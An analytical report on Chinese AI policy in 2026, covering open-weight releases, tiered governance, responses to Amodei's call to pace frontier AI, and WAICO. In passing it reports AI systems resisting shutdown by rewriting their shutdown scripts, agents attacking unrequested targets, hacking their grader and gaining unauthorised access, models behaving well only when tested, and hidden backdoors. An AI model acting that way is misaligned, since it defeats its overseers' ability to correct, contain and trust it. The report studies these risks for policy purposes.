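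Fixed question banks are especially prone to this problem. The national standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a reasonable way to remove known faults, but if the training and final test questions come from the same pool, a pass may show only that the model has learned to answer those questions.

China's strongest reply is that the state can compel developers to cooperate. Article 19 of the 2023 rules requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. By contrast, a US presidential order in mid-2026 called for a voluntary scheme that would give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before its release. Chinese inspectors could use their powers to read a model's recorded reasoning, compare how it behaves in tests and in real use, and look for signs of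 deception that a question bank would miss.

However, these powers bind the company, which may not know that its model behaves well only when tested. Inspectors would need ways to detect this, which researchers in every country are still developing. Article 19, like the rest of the 2023 rules, also has a gap for models used only in-house. That could change under safety standards covering development to deployment, which China was preparing in November, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports on the plan gave no timetable.

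## Why Beijing backs open models, and the limits it sets

Most of China's leading AI developers publish the weights of their models, so people abroad can run and alter them without asking the developer or a Chinese regulator. Xi Jinping endorsed the practice in his July speech. China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026) quotes him in English as calling on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Chinese companies and commentators argue that open models are in some ways safer than closed ones. Open models also bring China users and influence. But a model that anyone can copy is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand for human control, and during 2026 Chinese scholars, officials and companies discussed where to draw limits.

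### The argument from safety

Researchers who have a model's weights can test it as often as they like and study its internal signals, while people who use a closed model see only its answers and have to take the developer's word for the rest. DeepSeek used this argument in a policy published on 3 December 2026. It said that open distribution speeds up research and lets outsiders inspect how its models behave, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026).

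Such inspection has limits. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, considers the weights of Chinese models more open than their source (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*). Testers can catch a model misbehaving, but without the training data they can hardly prove that nobody trained it to misbehave in response to a secret phrase.

Openness can also help defenders. A bank with its own copy of a model can store customer data on its premises and keep using the model if a supplier's service fails. *DeepSeek首次划定AI安全红线，以后顶尖模型都不能随便开源了吗？* (数码风物志, 2026) reports that DeepSeek makes both points in its policy and adds that defences users can customise complement closed systems. However, attackers can use the same model. A bank can use AI to find a flaw in its software and fix it permanently, but attackers need to find only one bank that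 has not checked for flaws. The argument is therefore stronger for organisations with good engineers than for small ones with none.

For poorer countries, the main attraction of open models is access. Evan Freidin argues in the China Daily article that developers in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America can adapt Chinese models to their own languages at low cost. He concedes that open models can be misused. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University research report, argues that openness has made AI a tool, teacher and partner for ordinary workers, but warns that such benefits will not come automatically.

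Access counts as safety only in the broad sense of *anquan*, but the fear of losing a foreign supplier is realistic. According to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026), the Trump administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, in June 2026. The administration later eased the limits on Fable, but in July only selected American organisations could use Mythos. Someone who already has a copy of a model's weights cannot lose access this way.

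The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei apply the same reasoning to domestic models. They argue that a closed Chinese model would keep data in the country and under supervision, but its owner could still cut off the service. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes from such arguments that open weights fit Beijing's security priorities well. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run open-weight models offline and retrain them on classified data.

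### What China gains

Open weights also help China cope with a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers around the world improve it on their own machines, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it.

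The companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said that publishing a model makes a company famous and brings customers to its paid services. He added that Americans would not accept a closed service from a Chinese firm, so Zhipu had to publish its models to enter the American market.

Low prices reinforce the effect. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on a composite index of ability. Luong describes a loop in which more users produce more improved versions, which attract more users. She warns that American companies might keep the best models and still lose the power to set technical standards.

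Zhang Huibin welcomes that prospect. He argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". This complicates the promise of independence for governments in Africa or Latin America, which could escape reliance on an American service but end up following Chinese standards.

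These interests don't make the safety argument wrong, but they affect how long China is likely to support openness. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or turned to it out of necessity. If it is mostly necessity, support may weaken as Chinese models catch up. Some companies already hold back their best models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing the weights. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release everything, while its managers cared more about revenue.

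### How widely people use the models

Three figures give an idea of the scale:

- In 2025 downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time, according to Cheung and Wang.
- In January 2026 Reuters reported that Singapore's national AI programme had built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.
- By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the platform, according to Luong.

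These numbers measure interest better than use. A company may download a model ten times and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of customers. Many derivatives are probably experiments that nobody else runs. Still, even a rough count shows that no Chinese regulator could trace all the copies.

### Open and closed models in Framework 3.0

TC260 takes neither side in Framework 3.0. Its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms lists the faults of both kinds of model.

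| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| **Faults that TC260 lists** | The developer alone designs the safeguards; the rules are opaque; outsiders can hardly audit them; users cannot adjust them; the safeguards are poor at telling one situation from another | People may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards; nobody can update or repair all the copies |
| **An example** | A security engineer wants to test her own company's network, and the model refuses because it cannot tell her from a thief | She can loosen the safeguards on her copy, and so can the thief |

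The comparison is fair, but a closed model's faults are easier to correct. Its developer could open it to auditors or let trusted customers adjust the safeguards, though the developer may not want to and a foreign government may be unable to compel it. The developer of an open model cannot restore the safeguards in a copy that someone else has altered.

Removing a model's safeguards can take very little effort. Some are trained into its weights, and a user has to retrain the model or trick it to get past them. The rest are filters on the provider's servers, which are absent when people run the model themselves. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without such filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports.

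Concern about open models is older than Framework 3.0. Sheehan and Singer described the 2025 edition as partly a response to the global spread of such models. The new edition goes further. In the state television interview with Wen Yuheng, which 华侨网 reprinted, the interviewer said that Framework 3.0 strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and its supply chains. It also prohibits certain acts, which the interviewer called red lines but did not list, when downloading and using open models.

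Like the rest of the framework, these prohibitions are voluntary. Chinese regulators can still press domestic companies to respect them, but they have much less power over users abroad. Zheng notes that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot release leading models under the MIT licence, which lets people modify, distribute and sell what they download. The licence does not require users to follow the framework's prohibitions.

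Industry regulators can be stricter with the organisations they supervise. In June 2026 China's financial regulator told banks and insurers to manage the risks of open-source technology and to check the security of the models, data, chips and tools they rely on, according to National Business Daily's *金融监管总局* (2026). The stated aim was to keep AI applications "independent and controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*). Such a rule protects Chinese banks from tampered models but does not address how others use Chinese models elsewhere.

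### A release cannot be undone

Finding and repairing faults, as the framework recommends, works much less well for open models. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and in March testers discover that it gives usable help with a biological weapon. The developer can block such requests for everyone within hours if the model is closed. With an open model, the developer can take down the file and publish a safer version, but people who want the weapon will keep the old version. Tests before release therefore have to find every serious danger, which no developer can guarantee.

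Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the difficulty of recalling open weights in May 2026, at a discussion organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Gu also made a case for openness there, describing open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that there was not much reason to worry yet, because today's best Chinese models are so large that most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security. The United States has that computing power, but it also has stronger models of its own. The models' size would indeed slow down a group that wanted to run thousands of agents at once, but it is less of a barrier to someone who rents a few machines to prepare one attack. The argument also covers only threats to China, and a hospital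 in a third country may have more to fear from criminals than from the American government.

Another defence of openness is that it adds little danger if stronger closed models already exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in its November update that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Closed models are therefore far from secure, but their providers can watch for attacks, ban users and improve the safeguards. Developers of open models can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer. The lag gives defenders less than a year to prepare for an ability before an open model makes it available to everyone.

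*Beyond the binary*, a paper by the European think tank CFG, concludes that developers should decide how openly to release each model based on its risks and how well they have shown it to be safe. It advises governments against choosing either open or closed release for all models. Several Chinese scholars had already reached a similar position.

### Tiered governance

The Chinese name for this approach is tiered governance (分级管理). Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed one version at the court's discussion in May. DeepSeek adopted another as company policy in December.

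| | Least restricted | Intermediate | Most restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chen Bing's proposal for the state** | Basic, general-purpose technology: the developer files it with the authorities | Strategic and frontier technology: security assessment and export controls | Core technology that affects national security: no open release in principle, or only a limited one under strict control |
| **DeepSeek's own policy** | Weaker than the strongest open model: normal release after a safety assessment | At least equal to the strongest open model but below the world frontier: measures to reduce the risks, a committee's approval and tests without server-side safeguards | At or above the world frontier: release only with a documented margin of safety |

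Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or could be used to find flaws in computer systems. The weapons category addresses a clear danger, but the category for finding flaws could cover almost every good coding model, since programmers use the same ability to make their software safer.

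By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by state television, was explaining the logic of a tiered system to a general audience. Cheung and Wang took this as a sign that Beijing was moving towards such a system, but noted in August that it had not yet appeared in legislation. It remained an idea among legal scholars and in official media.

DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed version any company has put into practice. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), it grades each model separately on four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model with modest general abilities therefore gets a strict review if it is unusually good at hacking. The company also decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. That goes further than the CAC's filing procedure, which covers only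 public services.

The tests without server-side safeguards are sensible because anyone who downloads the model gets it without those safeguards. If the danger is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

The weak point is the test for stricter review, which compares a model with the best open model already available. That comparison makes sense for a single release, because a model slightly weaker than something anyone can download gives criminals little that is new. But every stronger release raises the threshold for all the models that follow. If a less careful rival publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek could give its own slightly weaker but equally dangerous model only the ordinary safety assessment.

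The company also judges itself. According to 数码风物志, its ethics committee has at least seven members from its own teams, including management, products and safety, and invites outside experts when it considers them necessary. Even conscientious members have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that wants to release the model.

### The talks about foreign access

On 7 July 2026, ten days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that regulators had met large technology companies to consider limits on foreign access to China's best models. The Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Cheung and Wang. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, Tan adds, and officials considered closer scrutiny of investors in AI start-ups. They raised the idea of treating leaks or thefts of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law.

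A government can restrict foreign access to a closed model by telling the company to block users abroad, but an open model that thousands of people in China can download will soon be available elsewhere. In practice, limiting foreign access to an open model would therefore mean not publishing it. Users abroad would keep the versions they had but fall further behind with each unpublished version.

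Such a limit would also weaken Xi's complaint that other countries stretch national security too far, and would give poorer countries reason to doubt the promise of shared technology. But it might keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. The reports suggest that officials were at least as concerned with protecting valuable technology from foreign rivals as with preventing misuse, so the models they held back would not necessarily be the most dangerous.

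In July, analysts warned that a change might be imminent because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the frontier, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). But Moonshot announced its powerful Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in mid-August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He pointed out that people who read Xi's line on open source as a final answer had overlooked the next part of the speech, which was about security. In his view, the Chinese government knows that openness and security can conflict but insists on having both.

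No official decision to restrict foreign access appears to have followed by early December 2026. In September Xi proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS countries, and DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in its December policy. The state encourages open models, TC260 warns users about them, and the companies largely decide for themselves which ones to release.

### American objections

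American critics object to China's open models mainly because they are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees criticised American companies for building on these models, according to the news service The Record. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They acknowledged that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good, but consider them a security risk that would take years to remove. They want the government to ban the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead.

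The House chairs do not want American infrastructure to depend on Chinese models, much as Chinese officials do not want their banks to depend on an American service. Open weights reduce both risks, because a company that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send data to the developer, and the developer cannot switch the model off. Companies that use the Chinese developers' online services do not get this protection.

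However, running a model locally does not remove backdoors or political bias from its weights. Inspection is supposed to deal with these, but China still lacks regular testing for such backdoors, China National Radio reported. An American company that adopts a Chinese model because it is open to inspection should check whether anyone has inspected it.

The US government would find it difficult to stop the models from spreading. An American rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026 the debate had shifted to bans and labels based on a model's country of origin. A ban could keep Chinese models out of government contracts, where officials can check what suppliers use, but it would be harder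 to apply to a derivative that a small company had retrained and renamed several times.

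## Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. Chinese officials and commentators responded to both requests together. Most attacked the treatment of China and said less about whether slower development would make AI safer.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI that helps build its successors could advance faster than people can control it, a danger Framework 3.0 also describes. The second is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more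 capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

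His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
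3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to China's Communist Party, in a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises in *The Race to What?*. If democracies slowed by more, he argues, those projects could pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were avoiding and perhaps dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, he wants the United States to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the equipment to make them. According to Stan, Amodei also wants it to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

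His company, Anthropic, had already taken this line in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, where it argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. The paper came out on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again supports both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". He calls a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

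Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the September essay the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. It was unclear how far they would limit themselves (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

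In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not yet ask anyone to use it.

### The Chinese replies

Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry gave the best-documented official answer. He warned against fearmongering and called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". The Global Times reported his remarks on the night of 14 September in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). In the quoted remarks, Guo neither rules out a slowdown on other terms nor says that AI's risks are under control.

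The commerce ministry's harsher remark about "technological hegemony", which Stan took from the Global Times, is less certain. Two later reports in that newspaper, Chen's and Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), quote the foreign ministry on the dispute but do not mention the commerce ministry. The accusation fits China's usual complaints about export controls, but without the commerce ministry's own text, it is poor evidence of what that ministry thinks about the pace of AI.

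Most of the detailed arguments came from experts whom the Global Times interviewed.

| Speaker | Position | Argument | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang Ligang | Technology policy commentator | Amodei wants China's cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models | Stan |
| Xiao Qian | AI governance scholar, Tsinghua University | Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models | Stan |
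| Liu Shaoshan | Head of embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen | Once people think AI decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" | Stan |
| Xin Qiang | Scholar of American politics, Fudan University | Rivalry pushes safety aside and makes common rules harder to agree | Chen |
| Ma Jihua | Technology industry analyst | American firms are nervous about Chinese models and want their rivals to slow down | Qi |
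| Li Yong | Researcher at a trade association | Talk of runaway AI excuses companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming edge | Qi |
| Zhou Mi | Researcher at a trade policy academy | Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others | Qi |

None of the seven experts speaks for the government, and a state newspaper chose whom to quote. Their agreement is better evidence of the position the newspaper wanted to present than of opinion among Chinese researchers.

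At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount". He and the other Chinese experts there rejected the American calls much more directly than Guo had, though they too were expressing their own views.

### Washington's refusal

When Beijing answered the head of an American company, the American government had already turned him down. On 13 September, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, though he also mentioned putting "guardrails" in place, according to a Reuters report cited by Chen. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the laboratories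 accountable but also to stay ahead.

These politicians were not obviously following public opinion. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

Trump's position on pace resembles Beijing's. Both governments want to continue at speed with safeguards, and each treats the other's progress as a reason to do so. The Chinese experts in Qi's article instead see a resemblance between Trump's officials and Amodei, arguing that both American camps want to contain China and disagree only about how. They are partly right, since Amodei, Johnson and Bessent all want to keep the American lead, but whether to slow American laboratories is a significant disagreement. Some American-style hawks think Amodei's plan would help China. Leavy (2026), for example, sides with Trump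 against it in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### The argument against a slowdown

No Chinese official appears to have set out the whole case in one place. Put together from the official texts and the experts' replies, it runs as follows:

1. Development comes first, and falling behind is itself a danger.
2. Engineers and regulators can treat AI's risks where they arise.
3. The slowdown that Americans propose would preserve an American lead.
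4. Rules should therefore target risky systems and leave the pace of development alone.

Gao's remark and Xi's talk of a historic opportunity support the first premise. The second premise is the working assumption of Framework 3.0, and the third comes mainly from the experts in the Global Times.

### Is falling behind a danger?

China has practical reasons to reject a slowdown. A country that depends on foreign AI can lose access to it, as foreigners did when Washington closed Anthropic's best models to them in June. It may also lose productivity and military strength. Amodei reasons the same way about the United States. His critic Bauschard agrees that a country that fails to build and adopt AI could lose markets, talent and influence.

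A lag at the frontier may not do all this damage. Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers to produce drones. He is responding to Amodei's fear of China, but the point applies equally to China's fear of falling behind. China is strong in manufacturing and in putting AI to use, and its hospitals and factories could keep adopting existing models during a slowdown at the frontier.

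A bigger difficulty is that the danger of falling behind depends on what the other side does. Suppose each government most wants to race while its rival slows down. Its second choice is that both slow down, its third that both race, and its last that it slows down alone. Each government then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would have preferred a joint slowdown. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It explains why neither country wants to go first, and so josefely turns from the failure of a one-sided slowdown to ways of verifying a mutual one. The first premise is therefore a good reason for China not to slow down alone, but it doesn't justify refusing to slow down if the United States verifiably did the same.

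The ranking also depends on the assumption that the winner of the race will control what it has built. A government that expected to lose control of the most advanced AI would not want to reach it first, and would prefer a joint slowdown even to racing alone.

A large American lead also carries a danger. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. An overwhelming American lead could convince them that they had little time left to act. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that one country's defensive measures can look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. If Chinese leaders see American chip controls this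 way, Amodei's plan may make them less willing to slow down.

### Can safeguards keep up?

TC260 and Amodei draw on the same kind of incident, and Amodei would also want the layers of protection that Framework 3.0 recommends for agents. He adds that developers need time to get those protections right before the next, more capable models arrive.

To support the case against a slowdown, the second premise therefore has to be that engineers can fix AI's faults quickly enough while development continues at full speed, not just that they can fix them. Ma Jihua told Chen that China is advancing technology and governance in parallel, but that describes the aim. China's official texts from the same month express less confidence.

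Those who want extra time also disagree about how much would help. Amodei speaks of a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, the short slowdown Amodei wants would burden China without solving the problem, although it could still allow time for a longer agreement. The argument so far does not provide the evidence needed to judge whether current safeguards work well enough without any extra time.

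### Would a slowdown preserve an American lead?

Amodei himself says coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the United States' lead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

Chip controls make this possible. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years, according to CNAS (2025), an American think tank. In January 2025 it also capped exports of computing power to most countries, but it later withdrew that rule. Smuggling and decisions in Washington have weakened the controls. By January 2026 new rules had opened the way to selling China some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, Analytics India Magazine reported. Amodei, who wants tighter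 controls, objected. He described the government's reasoning as a wish to bind China into American supply chains, and thought AI too powerful for that approach.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but American laboratories may not be that far ahead. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If democracies may slow down only by the size of their lead, a small lead allows only a short slowdown unless China agrees to slow down too or is held back. Chip controls are meant to hold it back. This gives Amodei a safety reason for the controls, but it also means that some of America's extra time would come from slowing China, whether or not China had agreed.

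The table uses an invented example to show how much the terms matter. In it, American laboratories are eight months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. The table gives the result after one year, in months of progress at normal speed.

| Terms | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Only the United States halves its pace | 6 | 12 | 2 |
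| Both halve their pace | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Both halve their pace, and chip controls slow China further | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A slowdown by the United States alone nearly eliminates its lead, which is why American opponents call the idea a gift to China. If both countries halve their pace while chip controls continue to slow China, the American lead grows, which gives Chinese critics grounds to object. Even an equal slowdown favors the United States more than it seems to, because at half speed China needs 16 months to make up the same eight months of progress.

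The example leaves out that Chinese companies learn from American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage of acting at home first, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. A one-sided slowdown would therefore set the United States back less than the table suggests.

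The gap in computing power makes the burden of a slowdown even more unequal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and regards this, more than a research lead of a few months, as the real US advantage. As AI takes over more research, extra computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Liang Wenfeng's estimate for his investors implies an even wider gap. On either estimate, the United States could slow down far more easily than China could. Parrack also considers what could change this, including a failure of export controls or a decision by China to pool its computing power in one project.

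### The proposers' motives

Many of the Chinese replies question American companies' motives for wanting a slowdown, as American critics have too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. A company in that position benefits if a slowdown preserves its lead.

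But a suspect motive is only a reason to check a claim. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but thinks companies should not be the ones to police it. There is also support for the danger beyond Amodei's word. TC260, which has no interest in protecting Anthropic, takes the same kind of incident seriously in Box 1. Some of the evidence also embarrasses the companies that supplied it. Chen reports that three days before the essay, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

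Ma Jihua told Qi he doubts that any American firm will really reduce its pace, because each one hopes its rivals will do so while it carries on as before. If he is right, only the plan's chip controls would take effect, and they fall on China alone. Amodei could answer that this is why he put embedded evaluators first. By late November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, who could report the company if it broke a promise to slow down. But their presence alone does not slow development, and a Chinese official would want to know who chooses them and whether they may tell foreigners what they find.

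### Risky systems or pace

If all three premises are true, China has good reason to reject a slowdown on Amodei's terms. But it would not follow that rules shouldn't limit the pace of development, because a slowdown on different terms might burden the two sides more fairly.

Regulating pace also differs less from regulating risky systems than the conclusion requires. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues define pacing as control over when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability. That is a rule about risky systems, and it would fit TC260's risk-grading scheme without affecting most of the industry.

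Some Chinese experts already favour restraint of this kind. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and foreign participants including Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Weng Chunlu's advice to plan for the worst case is consistent with this view. Xin Qiang criticises American anxiety about China in the Global Times, but also worries in the same article that the great powers will lack the basic coordination and safeguards to keep pace with the technology.

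None of them commits the state, and none has endorsed Amodei's plan. Still, the 2024 statement comes close to his November proposal for speed limits on recursive self-improvement, a process that also worries TC260. Agreement is therefore more likely on limiting AI systems that build their successors than on a general slowdown. Such a limit would not affect most of the development that Gao and Xi want.

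### Terms that could meet China's objection

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that Washington bargain with American restrictions, using the threat of throttling China's AI to reach a mutual agreement. Amodei, by contrast, would keep the export controls while the two countries cooperate on safety, which leaves China with less to gain from agreeing.

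One way to meet the objection is to set a ceiling on capability instead of a limit on speed. If both countries agreed that nobody would go beyond today's best American model until safeguards improved, American laboratories would have to stop first. In the invented example, Chinese laboratories could continue at full speed for another eight months before they reached the ceiling. The agreement would mainly hold back the leader, and China would catch up. Americans who think a Chinese lead would be dangerous might accept parity under a ceiling, but under Amodei's condition, that democracies slow only by the size of their lead, they would have no margin if China then broke the agreement.

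A limit on computing power would be easier to observe. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries cap how many gigawatts of additional data centres they build, reasoning that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of capacity. Equal additions would narrow the relative gap. If the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each adds one, the ratio falls from 9:1 to 5:1. But better chips do more computing per gigawatt, so an equal cap would still favour the United States as long as export controls left China with inferior chips.

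Chip controls would therefore have to be part of almost any bargain that China regarded as fair. Washington could relax them in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the limits. The order matters because either side can abandon a promise to slow down, but the United States can't take back chips it has already sold. China, in turn, worries that it will slow down first and the controls will stay.

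Lifland suggests that the United States pause AI research and development first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American laboratories would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would answer Ma's charge that the companies only want others to slow down, but the United States would lose some of its lead while the talks lasted. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends smaller first steps, such as a shared way to define urgent safety concerns and some exchange of AI research. Neither government would have to give up its place in the race to take these steps.

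## Talks and institutions offered in place of a slowdown

Beijing rejects a slowdown but offers other governments ways to manage AI risks together. In July 2026 it founded an international organisation for cooperation on AI, and in September it agreed with Washington on regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these limits how fast anyone develops AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

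The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began with a signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" for all humanity. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

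The World AI Cooperation Organization's 29 founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. According to Fudan University (2026), seven more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

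Hajdari (2026) points out in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that the United States, Britain and the European Union did not join WAICO. Without the United States, any limit that WAICO set on frontier AI would apply to Chinese laboratories but not to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. WAICO may not be able to set such a limit anyway, since the ministry's account of the founding agreement mentions no power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or penalise a member. Framework 3.0 gives WAICO a role in its principle on cooperation, but the framework is voluntary Chinese guidance and cannot give it powers over foreign companies.

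The most concrete promise so far is 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year across all of them. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the global South's call for a greater say in AI rules. That call is reasonable, since Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the main AI summits. A country without a frontier laboratory may also care more about training and cheap models than about the pace of research in California. But such a country would still suffer if an AI system escaped human control, and WAICO has not yet offered it any protection against that.

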